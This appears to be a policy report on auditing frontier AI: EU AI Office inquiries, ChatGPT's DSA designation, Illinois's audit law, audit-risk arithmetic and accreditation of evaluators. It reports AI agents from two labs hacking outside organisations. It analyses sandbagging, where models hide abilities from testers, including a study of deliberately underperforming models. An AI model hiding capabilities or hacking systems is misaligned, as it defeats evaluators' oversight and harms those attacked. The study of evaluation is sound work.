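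The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These are good questions to start with because the answers would show whether outside evaluations affect a company's decisions.

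In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the Office's reach. If they are right, the law could require providers to evaluate models before release but give the Office little power to act when an evaluation goes wrong. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

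### ChatGPT under two laws

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, including the yearly independent audit.

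OpenAI therefore faces two different outside checks. Under the Code, evaluators test its models for severe risks, usually before release. Under the DSA, an auditor will examine whether OpenAI properly assessed and reduced the risks of ChatGPT as a service. Audits of the first platforms became public about 15 months after the platforms' duties began, so ChatGPT's first audit may not appear until early 2028.

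Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to limit duplication with the DSA. If a model is built into a designated platform or search engine, the provider's corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" through the DSA's risk rules, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A broad reading of the recital could let OpenAI substitute ChatGPT's DSA risk assessment for some of its work under Article 55. Harmful manipulation is the most likely example, because it overlaps with the risks to elections and users' wellbeing that the DSA covers.

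There are good reasons to read the recital narrowly. A recital helps people interpret a law but does not create an exemption by itself. OpenAI also sells access to its models outside ChatGPT, and the DSA assessment would not cover that use. The DSA was not written to address loss of control or a model's help with biological weapons, though its "public security" category might cover some of the consequences. OpenAI's commitments under the Code remain in place however the recital is read.

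The recital does not apply in reverse, so even a thorough model evaluation would not excuse OpenAI from the DSA audit. The evaluation could still be useful evidence for the auditor, whose access to OpenAI's data should include outside evaluators' reports on the models behind ChatGPT where they are relevant to the service's risks.

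## What will Illinois auditors of frontier developers have to certify?

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, a decision the EU's Code of Practice largely leaves to developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. No other US state requires independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

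The Act treats a model as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold. A company is a "large frontier developer" if it trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

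The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

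Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a published safety framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

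The state attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework, or makes certain misleading statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even a company that barely passes the revenue threshold takes in more than $1 million a day, so bad publicity from an audit will probably worry developers more than the fine.

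### What goes into the report

Section 10(d) requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The developer chooses and pays the auditor, subject to some independence rules. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by working with outside specialists. A research group such as METR has the technical staff but might have to show that it can carry out an audit. Nobody certifies auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

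The auditor is entitled to all materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. However, the developer can make her read them on its premises and bar her from taking notes or keeping copies. These limits are sensible for a document describing how a model helped with a pathogen. If the developer applied them to ordinary test logs and minutes, it would be hard for her to defend her conclusion a year later or for another auditor to check it.

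Her report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each, the rationale for it, and any recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it gave senior staff the authority to carry out its obligations
- the people involved in the audit, their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
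- the audit's methods and the kind of information she reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit"

The lead auditor certifies her own findings about compliance and doesn't have to certify that any model is safe. For the imagined release, she would report that the company launched a version it had not tested, give the company's reason for the extra two weeks of training, and perhaps recommend software that blocks the release of untested versions.

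The Act does not specify a level of assurance. The DSA expressly requires reasonable assurance, and the word "audit" suggests that Illinois lawmakers wanted something similar. But an auditor who mostly interviewed staff and read summaries might claim to have done enough, so readers will have to judge the level of assurance from the description of her methods. The Act also doesn't explain how "substantially complied" relates to the list of deviations, so an auditor could give a favourable overall finding and still list several serious breaches.

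Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version, and Section 10 gives them no clear right to the full report. The Act does exempt any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, which suggests they might obtain one in other ways. The redaction rules are part of Section 10, so the following year's auditor could arguably check whether the developer removed too much.

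### How close the audit comes to the model

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the Act, and most of that section's duties concern documents and procedures. Crowell & Moring describe the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which makes them sound more technical than the Act requires.

| Duty in Section 10 | What an auditor can check | How close this gets to the model's abilities |
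|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on ten topics | Whether it covers each one | Not close |
| Follow the framework | Logs, contracts and approvals for each promise | Depends on which tests the developer promised |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Whether its summaries match the full assessments | Covers the reporting of results, not the quality of the tests |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Whether they arrived on schedule and match the full assessments | Same as above |
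| Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Public claims against internal evidence | Potentially very close |

The audit doesn't cover the Act's sections on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to serious incidents, so the auditor would still look at some of the same records.

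One of the framework's ten topics is "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of safeguards. The developer has to describe its approach, but the Act sets no minimum amount of outside testing. The auditor can check a specific promise, such as 20 business days of outside testing for every new model, but she can check little if the developer promises outside testing "where appropriate". The transparency report must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so she can catch a developer that exaggerates their role.

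This gives developers a reason to promise less. A specific commitment is easier to audit and easier to break, and breaking it can lead to a fine. A developer may also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The imagined company could have amended its framework just before launch to allow two more weeks of training after the tests. The auditor might then have found no breach, even though the model would have been no better tested. Outsiders would at least have learned of the change from the published justification.

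### Misleading statements about risk

Section 10(f) could lead the auditor to examine substance more closely. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Because she audits compliance with this requirement, she should at least compare the developer's public claims with what its staff knew.

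Suppose a system card states that a model gives amateurs no significant help with biological weapons, but an internal trial found that it raised their success rate at a key laboratory step from 10% to 30%. The auditor can find this contradiction in the company's files without running her own test.

The harder case is a company whose tests found nothing because nobody switched off the model's refusals. Its statement might be false even though every record supports it. The Act excuses such a statement if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", and the staff may have honestly believed the result. But whether it was reasonable to rely on such a weak test depends on how well the test elicited the model's capabilities, which the auditor could probably judge only with an evaluator's help.

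Auditors may resist this reading. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation from its DSA audit of Facebook, and an Illinois auditor could similarly argue that only a court should decide whether a statement is misleading. But the Act requires her to describe whether the developer complied, with no exception for Section 10(f). She could reasonably compromise by listing the claims that conflict with the evidence and leaving their legal status to the attorney general.

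Even on the broadest reading, the Act does not require the auditor to test a model. She may want to if she cannot otherwise judge an important claim, and a model could perhaps count as one of the "materials" she reasonably needs. But the only materials the Act names are unredacted versions of published documents, so a developer could dispute her right to run tests.

### Whether the auditing standards exist

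The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but opponents argued that no such standards exist for frontier AI safety. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the technology trade association's testimony to a House committee in May, makes this argument most fully. NetChoice complained that the bill contained no audit method and no system for certifying auditors, and that nobody had a plan for developing the missing standards. It argued that companies would risk a fine for failing to do something impossible, because they could find neither qualified auditors nor standards for them to apply. NetChoice wanted lawmakers to remove the audit clause, or at least delay it until a study had shown that the necessary expertise and standards existed.

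The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also argued, in *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026), that there was no credible or standardised system for such audits. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026).

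The objection is only partly right, because standards for carrying out an audit exist. ISAE 3000 works for almost any subject with suitable criteria, and BDO used it to audit X. The Act's wording is clumsy, since American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. But a court would probably accept a suitable standard for other kinds of assurance. The field has not agreed on how a frontier developer ought to manage catastrophic risk, but an auditor can work without that agreement because she measures the developer against the Act and the developer's own framework.

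Some of NetChoice's other complaints don't apply to the law as enacted. NetChoice objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and asked whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable. The final law has no such ban, so auditors won't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. They would face a similar problem only if a developer's framework promised not to release models whose risk was unacceptable.

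The objection is strongest when a framework is vague. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor should normally turn down an engagement whose criteria are unsuitable. Illinois requires the developer to find an auditor, but no auditor has to accept, so careful firms might decline to audit a vague framework and leave the work to less careful ones. The Act also lacks the EU Code's exemption for a developer that searches properly and finds nobody qualified. The attorney general might not sue in such a case, but a developer could not count on that.

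### How supporters answered

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told lawmakers that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. His statement is a better answer to the objection that there are no auditors than to the objection that there is no agreed method. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditor's qualifications and the report's contents, according to Schweikert. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others.

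*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the objection weak because the delay gives auditors time to prepare and the audit itself is modest. It covers compliance with the developer's own framework, not the model's abilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The center also expects the law to speed up the development of standards. It concedes that auditors cannot meaningfully check promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", and suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

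The DSA gives some support to this optimism. Accounting firms audited 19 services in the first round, though nobody had done such audits before. But they had a detailed procedure from the European Commission and still withheld many of the most important conclusions. The Illinois Act does not direct any agency to write a similar procedure, so the proposed guidance matters more than its non-binding status suggests.

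OpenAI and Anthropic, which will face the audits, supported the bill. In *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, published in the Daily Herald, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary argued that the state would no longer have to rely on companies "simply asserting" that they had complied. She added that auditors must share their findings with state officials, but did not mention that the developer may redact them first. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever" as models become more powerful.

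Neither company's statement directly addresses the missing standards. Their support still carries some weight because they would pay the fines if an audit proved impossible. But they also have reason to prefer an audit against rules they write themselves to a more intrusive check. Setting out OpenAI's position in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) treats independent audits as essential but warns against states conducting "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better. There is a good argument for leaving tests that need classified knowledge to the federal government, but doing so means that the state audit OpenAI endorses is mostly a check of procedures.

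### California, New York and Congress

California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Neither law requires an audit. California's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits, and the RAISE Act originally included them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights blames their removal from New York's law on heavy influence from industry.

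The amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, is otherwise very close to the Illinois law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same maximum penalties, and nearly the same rules on frameworks and misleading statements. New York can also fine a developer that breaks its framework, but it doesn't require an independent auditor to look for the breach. The Illinois audits may partly make up for this. A developer will probably use one framework in all three states, so if an Illinois auditor publicly reports a material deviation, New York's attorney general can read about it and open a case.

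A bill before the New York State Senate (2026) would also require a yearly report from a "third party verifier", and the New York State Assembly (2026) has a bill with the same title. The Senate bill differs from the Illinois Act in several useful ways.

| | Illinois Act | New York Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Vague frameworks | No specific duty to report vagueness | The verifier reports where the framework needs more clarity or detail |
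| Public statements | The auditor checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements | The verifier reports statements that are inconsistent with her findings |
| State access to the report | Redacted copy | Unredacted copy for inspection on request |
| Public summary | The developer publishes it | The verifier publishes it |
| Choice of assessor | The developer chooses any competent firm without a financial interest | From 2029, the developer must choose a firm accredited by the state |

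The New York wording on public statements seems better because it lets a verifier report that a company's claim conflicts with her findings without deciding whether the claim was legally misleading or made in good faith. The duty to identify vague passages would also let her criticise a framework that is too vague to violate, though not reject one that is clear but lax.

A future federal law could replace the Illinois rules for developers that choose to follow it, but only if it required audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills now in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of one of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, described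 in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, would have required independent audits.

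## Can materiality and the audit risk model be applied to frontier AI?

Illinois auditors will have to list a developer's "material deviations", so they need a way to decide which deviations matter. They must also decide how much checking is enough before they sign. Financial auditors use materiality for the first decision. For the second, they use the audit risk model, which relates the amount of checking to the chance of giving a wrong opinion. Both are useful for frontier AI, but auditors will have to judge materiality without percentage thresholds, and the risk model can only help them plan.

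### Materiality in a financial audit

Under *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), a standard from the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), materiality in company accounts depends on the economic decisions of the people who use them. Auditors often start from a percentage, and the FRC gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue for a non-profit organisation. At 5%, a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of £200 million would have a materiality level of £10 million. Its auditor would plan tests around a lower figure, perhaps £7 million, because smaller errors can add up to more than £10 million and the auditor will probably miss some of them.

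The percentage is only a first step. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a company that overstated its profit by 4% and treated the error as immaterial because it was below 5%, and rejects this reasoning. A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, affects compliance with regulations or a loan agreement, raises managers' pay, or conceals an unlawful transaction. If the manufacturer recorded a £50,000 bribe as a consulting fee, the amount would be only 1/200 of its materiality level, but most shareholders would want to know about it.

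Errors like the bribe are also hard to find, and the FRC accepts that auditors cannot practicably design tests to catch every error that is material only because of its nature. Financial auditors can accept this gap because most of what investors care about can be measured in money. In frontier AI, most of what an auditor checks would fall into the gap. For example, a false claim that a model cannot help with biological weapons matters because of its subject, and it cannot be measured in money.

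### The audit risk model

The model breaks audit risk into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. The auditor can change only detection risk. She decides how much audit risk she can accept, estimates inherent and control risk, and works out how good her tests need to be.

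*AS 2315*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit sampling, includes a version of the audit risk model that splits detection risk in two. In one example, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at its maximum, 1.0. The company's controls would miss half of all material errors, and her broad comparisons of the figures would miss 30% of the errors that got past the controls. Her detailed tests can then miss up to 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%, of the errors that remain. If the controls missed only 10%, the risk would already be below 5% and she might not need detailed tests at all. An AI developer with a well-regarded safety team could use the same reasoning to argue against outside testing.

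### How the DSA changes the terms

The European Commission adapts the same three risks to compliance in its rules for DSA audits. The last column of this table applies them to a developer's claim that its model is below a danger threshold.

| Term | Financial audit | DSA audit | Claim about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | An error or omission in the accounts | An omission, misrepresentation or error in what the platform tells the auditor, or in the test environment it provides | The developer says the model is below the threshold when it is not |
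| Inherent risk | The chance of a material error without controls | The risk of non-compliance that comes from the service, its context or the duty itself | The chance that the claim would be false if the developer made no checks |
| Control risk | The chance that the company's controls miss the error | The risk that the platform's controls do not prevent, detect and correct a misstatement in time | The chance that the developer's tests and reviews miss the error |
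| Detection risk | The chance that the auditor misses it | The risk that the auditor misses a misstatement relevant to compliance | The chance that the outside check misses it |
| Audit risk | The chance of approving materially wrong accounts | The risk of any incorrect opinion or conclusion | The chance that a false claim gets through every check |

The DSA defines its audit risks too inconsistently for them to be multiplied. Inherent risk is about non-compliance, while control risk and detection risk are about misstatements, and a platform that breaks a rule and honestly reports it to its auditor is non-compliant but has made no misstatement. The Commission requires the auditor to write a risk analysis for each obligation before testing starts and to update it if new evidence materially changes the assessment, but it doesn't require the auditor to multiply the risks.

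For AI, it would help to broaden the definition of a misstatement to cover the test environment as well as documents. A developer that gave an evaluator an outdated copy of its model would then have made a misstatement, even if all its documents were accurate.

The Commission's definition of materiality is less helpful. It treats a deviation as material if it "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions". Financial auditors ask whether an error would matter to readers, but this definition refers only to the auditor's own conclusions, so it gives her little help in deciding which deviations should affect them.

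### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the imagined company claims that its new model is below a threshold for cyberattacks, and the evaluator wants an audit risk of no more than 5%. The model is much more capable than the last one, so he sets inherent risk at 0.8. He thinks the company's own tests and reviews would catch half of all false claims, which makes control risk 0.5. The highest detection risk he can accept is:

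0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5%

Suppose also that a model above the threshold would complete a key task in 2% of independent attempts. The chance of no success in *n* attempts is then 0.98^*n*, which first falls below 12.5% at 103 attempts.

Auditors already use this arithmetic. In a PCAOB example, an auditor will tolerate a control that fails up to 5% of the time, and she finds no failures in a sample of 60 records. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so she may conclude that the risk of being wrong is acceptably low.

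The evaluator also has to consider sandbagging. If there is a probability *h* that the model hides the ability throughout the test, his detection risk becomes:

*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.98^*n*

| Chance that the model hides the ability throughout | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 103 |
| 5% | 126 |
| 10% | 178 |
| 12% | 256 |
| 20% | No number is enough |

More attempts reduce only the second part of the formula. If the chance of hiding is 20%, detection risk cannot fall below 20%, so the evaluator cannot get it down to 12.5%.

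Auditors call the part of audit risk that more sampling cannot reduce "non-sampling risk". In the PCAOB's example, an auditor asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books, which cannot reveal debts the company left out. The PCAOB's version of the risk model assumes that the audit firm's quality controls have made non-sampling risk negligible. That is a much bigger assumption for a model evaluation, where a hidden ability, an unsuitable task or a missing software tool could spoil every attempt in the same way.

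### Problems with the inputs

Nobody knows what the inherent risk should be. The Commission tells DSA auditors to use earlier audits and, where available, reports on similar services. KPMG's counts of negative conclusions give them a rough starting point. No similar record exists of how often frontier developers wrongly place a model below a threshold. If the evaluator set inherent risk at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the formula would require only 35 attempts, and at 0.1 it would require none. A developer paying for the test would probably prefer the lower figures, and the evaluator would have little evidence to argue against them.

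Control risk is a little easier to estimate because the evaluator or an auditor can examine the controls. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort these controls into three levels. Model-level controls include tests for dangerous abilities and filters on harmful outputs, system-level controls include access restrictions and monitoring, and governance-level controls include release approvals and board oversight. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about governance to last longest and assurance about the model level to go out of date fastest, as new jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and model designs appear. An estimate of 0.5 for control risk could therefore be reasonable in January and much too low by June, even if the company still followed the same approval process.

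The three risks are also unlikely to be independent. Strictly, detection risk should be the chance that the evaluator misses an error the developer has already missed. Imagine 100 models that are all above the threshold, 10 of which hide the ability from every tester. The developer's tests miss 50 of the models, including all 10 that hide it, so the share hiding the ability rises from 10% to 20% among the models that reach the evaluator. The evaluator may have budgeted for 178 attempts, but no number of attempts would expose those 10. Shared methods also link the risks, because an evaluator who repeats the developer's tests is likely to repeat its mistakes.

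Financial auditors also face deception, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 200* (2022), which now has a 2025 edition, warns that collusion can defeat their procedures. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI companies, partly to show how much deception a check could have caught. An audit at the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, cannot detect intentional concealment. Only the highest level could rule out materially significant deception by the company, and it is not yet feasible.

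But a model might hide an ability without anyone at the company knowing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to distinguish models built to underperform from harmless models with odd habits, such as switching languages. It studied transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. In the first phase, it misclassified all but one of the models. Because the underperformance was built in on purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary models hide abilities. But it suggests an evaluator would have trouble defending a figure of 10% over one of 20%.

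False alarms also matter more in frontier AI than in accounting. The FRC leaves them out of its definition of audit risk because they are ordinarily insignificant, and the PCAOB expects further work to correct most of them. But further work may not settle whether an AI model is hiding something. The Commission's broader definition, which covers any incorrect conclusion, therefore seems to fit AI better.

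### Problems with the scale of losses

A financial auditor can compare an error with profit because both are amounts of money. An evaluator has no equivalent total. The Illinois Act's thresholds for a catastrophe apply to the harm from an incident, and they don't help an evaluator judge how large an error in a test score must be to be material.

A single missed danger can also outweigh everything else the evaluator found. Ninety-nine correct claims about a model do not make up for a false one about pathogens. If 20 models each carried an audit risk of 5%, one false claim would get through on average. Investors might accept that rate for ordinary company accounts, but it seems far too high for claims about weapons that could kill thousands of people.

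A stricter target, such as an audit risk of 1%, would require the evaluator's detection risk to be no higher than 2.5%. The evaluator would need 183 attempts if he were certain that the model was not hiding anything, and even a 3% chance that it was would make the target impossible to meet.

### The model as a planning tool

Accountants can reasonably reply to many of these objections that the model was never meant to measure anything. The FRC describes risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement, not precise measurement. The PCAOB says its formula omits some relevant factors, but that some auditors find it useful for planning. On this view, it does not matter much that 0.8 is a guess, as long as a higher guess leads to more testing.

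Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, explains why this reply is incomplete. The simple formula gives the chance that an error occurs and then survives every check. Someone reading a clean opinion wants to know the chance that there is an error, given that the checks found nothing. Leslie, who worked at the accounting firm Clarkson Gordon, recommends a different formula for this:

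(inherent risk × control risk × detection risk) ÷ [(inherent risk × control risk × detection risk) + (1 − inherent risk)]

The difference is large in the illustrative case. Of 100 claims, 80 would be false without any checks. The developer catches and withdraws 40 of these, and the evaluator catches 35 of the remaining 40, leaving five false claims. If there are no false alarms, the 20 true claims also survive. The evaluator therefore approves 25 claims, five of which are false, so readers of the clean reports face a risk of 20% rather than the 5% the evaluator planned for.

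To bring the readers' risk down to 5%, he would need a detection risk of about 2.6%. That takes 181 attempts, assuming no sandbagging.

In Leslie's own examples, the two formulas nearly agree when errors are unlikely. At an inherent risk of 0.25, the simple formula gives a risk of 0.75% and his gives 0.99%. At 0.75, the figures are 2.25% and 8.26%. So the simple formula is most misleading when an error is likely from the start, which is probably the case for a model close to a danger threshold. At an inherent risk of 1.0, his formula gives 100%, because an auditor who is certain that an error exists should not believe a test that fails to find it. The PCAOB's "maximum" inherent risk of 1.0 therefore makes sense as an instruction to be careful but not as a literal probability.

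Leslie also argues that auditors should plan with a model consistent with the one they later use to judge the evidence. Otherwise, an auditor who finds no errors just assumes she has reached her target. He is right, and the argument is even stronger for AI, where the public may care more about the final probability than about how the evaluator planned the work.

The calculation can still help an evaluator decide what to do next. If the chance that the model is hiding an ability is small, he can run more attempts; at $50 each, going from 103 to 178 would cost $3,750. If that chance is 20%, he should spend the money on fine-tuning or ask for access to the model's internal activity, since either might reveal a hidden ability. If the developer refuses, he can explain why the test cannot support the claim with the confidence the developer wants.

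An evaluator should publish the number of attempts, the lowest success rate they could have detected, and their assumptions about sandbagging, so that readers who find those assumptions too generous can recalculate the risk. The report should not state "5% audit risk", because readers would take the figure for a measurement.

### Materiality as a changed deployment decision

Materiality can work without a percentage. Under the accounting definition quoted in the SEC staff's bulletin, an item is material if correcting it would probably have "changed or influenced" the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report. For frontier AI, the most important judgement is whether to deploy a model, and under what conditions. A deviation could therefore count as material if it would have changed a deployment decision, for example by leading to a delay, an extra safeguard, a smaller group of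 users or no deployment. Deployment should include use inside the company, since a model can cause harm before its public release.

Take again the company that adds safeguards once a model scores 40% on a biology test. If it reports 39% and the correct score is 41%, the two-point error is material because it hides that the model has reached the threshold. If it reports 10% and the correct score is 20%, the error is probably immaterial to this decision, even though the correct score is twice the reported one. The error may still indicate careless testing, so the auditor should look for the same mistake elsewhere. She should also consider small errors together, because three of them could move a score past 40% even if none would alone.

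In the imagined release, a reasonable executive who knew about the two untested weeks would have postponed the launch and repeated the tests, as the company's rules required. The deviation is therefore material even if later tests find no change, because the auditor should judge the decision by what people could have known at the time.

The test has to refer to a reasonable decision-maker, not the actual executive. Otherwise, a company determined to launch regardless of the results could argue that no deviation was ever material. A similar problem would arise if a framework set no clear consequences for a bad result. The auditor could then ask whether a regulator or a major customer would have acted differently.

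Evaluators should treat imprecise scores differently from how auditors treat imprecise accounts. The SEC staff cite an accounting principle that larger deviations may be immaterial when an item is hard to estimate. This is reasonable for the cost of a lawsuit, but in AI evaluations it would reward developers for weak testing. For example, a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate above 50%. If the threshold is 50%, the evaluator should treat the uncertainty as material, because a careful decision-maker might want more tests before launch.

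Intent matters too. The SEC staff say that small deliberate errors can be significant evidence of materiality, since managers presumably thought the result would matter to readers. An auditor who found that a company had dropped its best elicitation method to keep a score at 39% could likewise treat that choice as evidence of materiality.

Under this definition, the success rate used in the risk model should be the lowest rate that would change the deployment decision. The illustrative calculation assumed 2%. With detection risk still at 12.5% and no sandbagging, the evaluator would need 20 attempts to detect a 10% success rate, 103 for 2%, and 415 for 0.5%. A company that sets the rate on its own can make a short test look sufficient by choosing a high one, so the evaluator or a regulator should help set it before testing begins.

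## Should AI assessors be accredited as testing laboratories or as certification bodies?

An evaluator can publish all their assumptions and still be bad at testing, and most readers could not tell. In product safety, accreditation bodies address this problem by assessing the organisations that test and certify products. For example, a kettle maker sends a kettle to a testing laboratory, which measures how hot the handle gets and issues a test report. A certification body compares the report with the safety standard, perhaps visits the factory, and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, checks that both the laboratory and the certification body are competent and impartial. Systems like this took decades to build, usually in response to market failures and crises, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*.

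Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, jointly publish a standard for each role.

| Standard | Who follows it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Recognition that an assessor is competent for a defined task |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Test reports and calibration certificates |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspection reports, which may rest on professional judgement |
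| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Certificates for how an organisation runs its work |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Certificates for a product |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of proficiency tests | Comparisons of laboratories' results |

A capability evaluation resembles laboratory work, while a compliance audit is closer to certifying a management system. A firm that does both could seek both kinds of accreditation, since one organisation can hold several.

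### What a laboratory has to show

ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, requires a laboratory to use valid methods, estimate its measurement uncertainty, trace its results to recognised references, and compare its performance with other laboratories' where possible. *Testing Laboratories*, published by the accreditation body IAS, explains that the accreditation body then monitors the laboratory periodically. It is easy to see how a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water would meet these requirements, but most of the equivalents for testing whether a model can break into networks are missing or incomplete.

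| Requirement | Lead in water | A model's ability to attack networks | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated method | The method finds known amounts of lead | The test detects the ability in models known to have it | No agreed process for validating methods |
| Reference material | Water with a certified lead content | A frozen model with a known ability | Frozen open models, but without certified abilities |
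| Traceability | Calibrations that lead back to a recognised standard | A link from the score to an agreed unit of ability | No agreed unit |
| Uncertainty statement | A concentration with a margin of error | A success rate with a margin that covers chance and the choice of method | Margins that may cover only chance |
| Proficiency test | Several laboratories measure the same water | Several evaluators test the same model | Occasional joint exercises |

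Traceability is probably the hardest to supply. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines it as an unbroken chain of calibrations back to recognised standards, with an uncertainty at each stage. METR's estimates use a well-defined unit, hours of human work, but a task that takes one professional 16 hours might take another 30. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds little metrology, the science of measurement, in AI evaluation and describes many results as incomparable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that better measurement would also help developers by reducing the need for large safety margins. The company that adds safeguards at 40% on its biology test, for example, could then set a higher trigger.

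AI evaluators can partly meet the need for a reference material. They can all download the same open weights, which is easier than preparing identical bottles of water. It is harder to establish the model's true ability without relying on the tests being checked. One option is to train a model to have an ability and hide it, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* did. Missing the hidden ability would reveal a weakness in an evaluator's method, but finding it would not prove that the evaluator could find one that arose without being planted.

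NIST, the US standards institute, has a related programme that tests volunteers' models on secret data, so nobody can train on the answers. Its first three tasks involve image analysis, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The programme measures models rather than evaluators, so it is not a proficiency test.

### When several evaluators test one model

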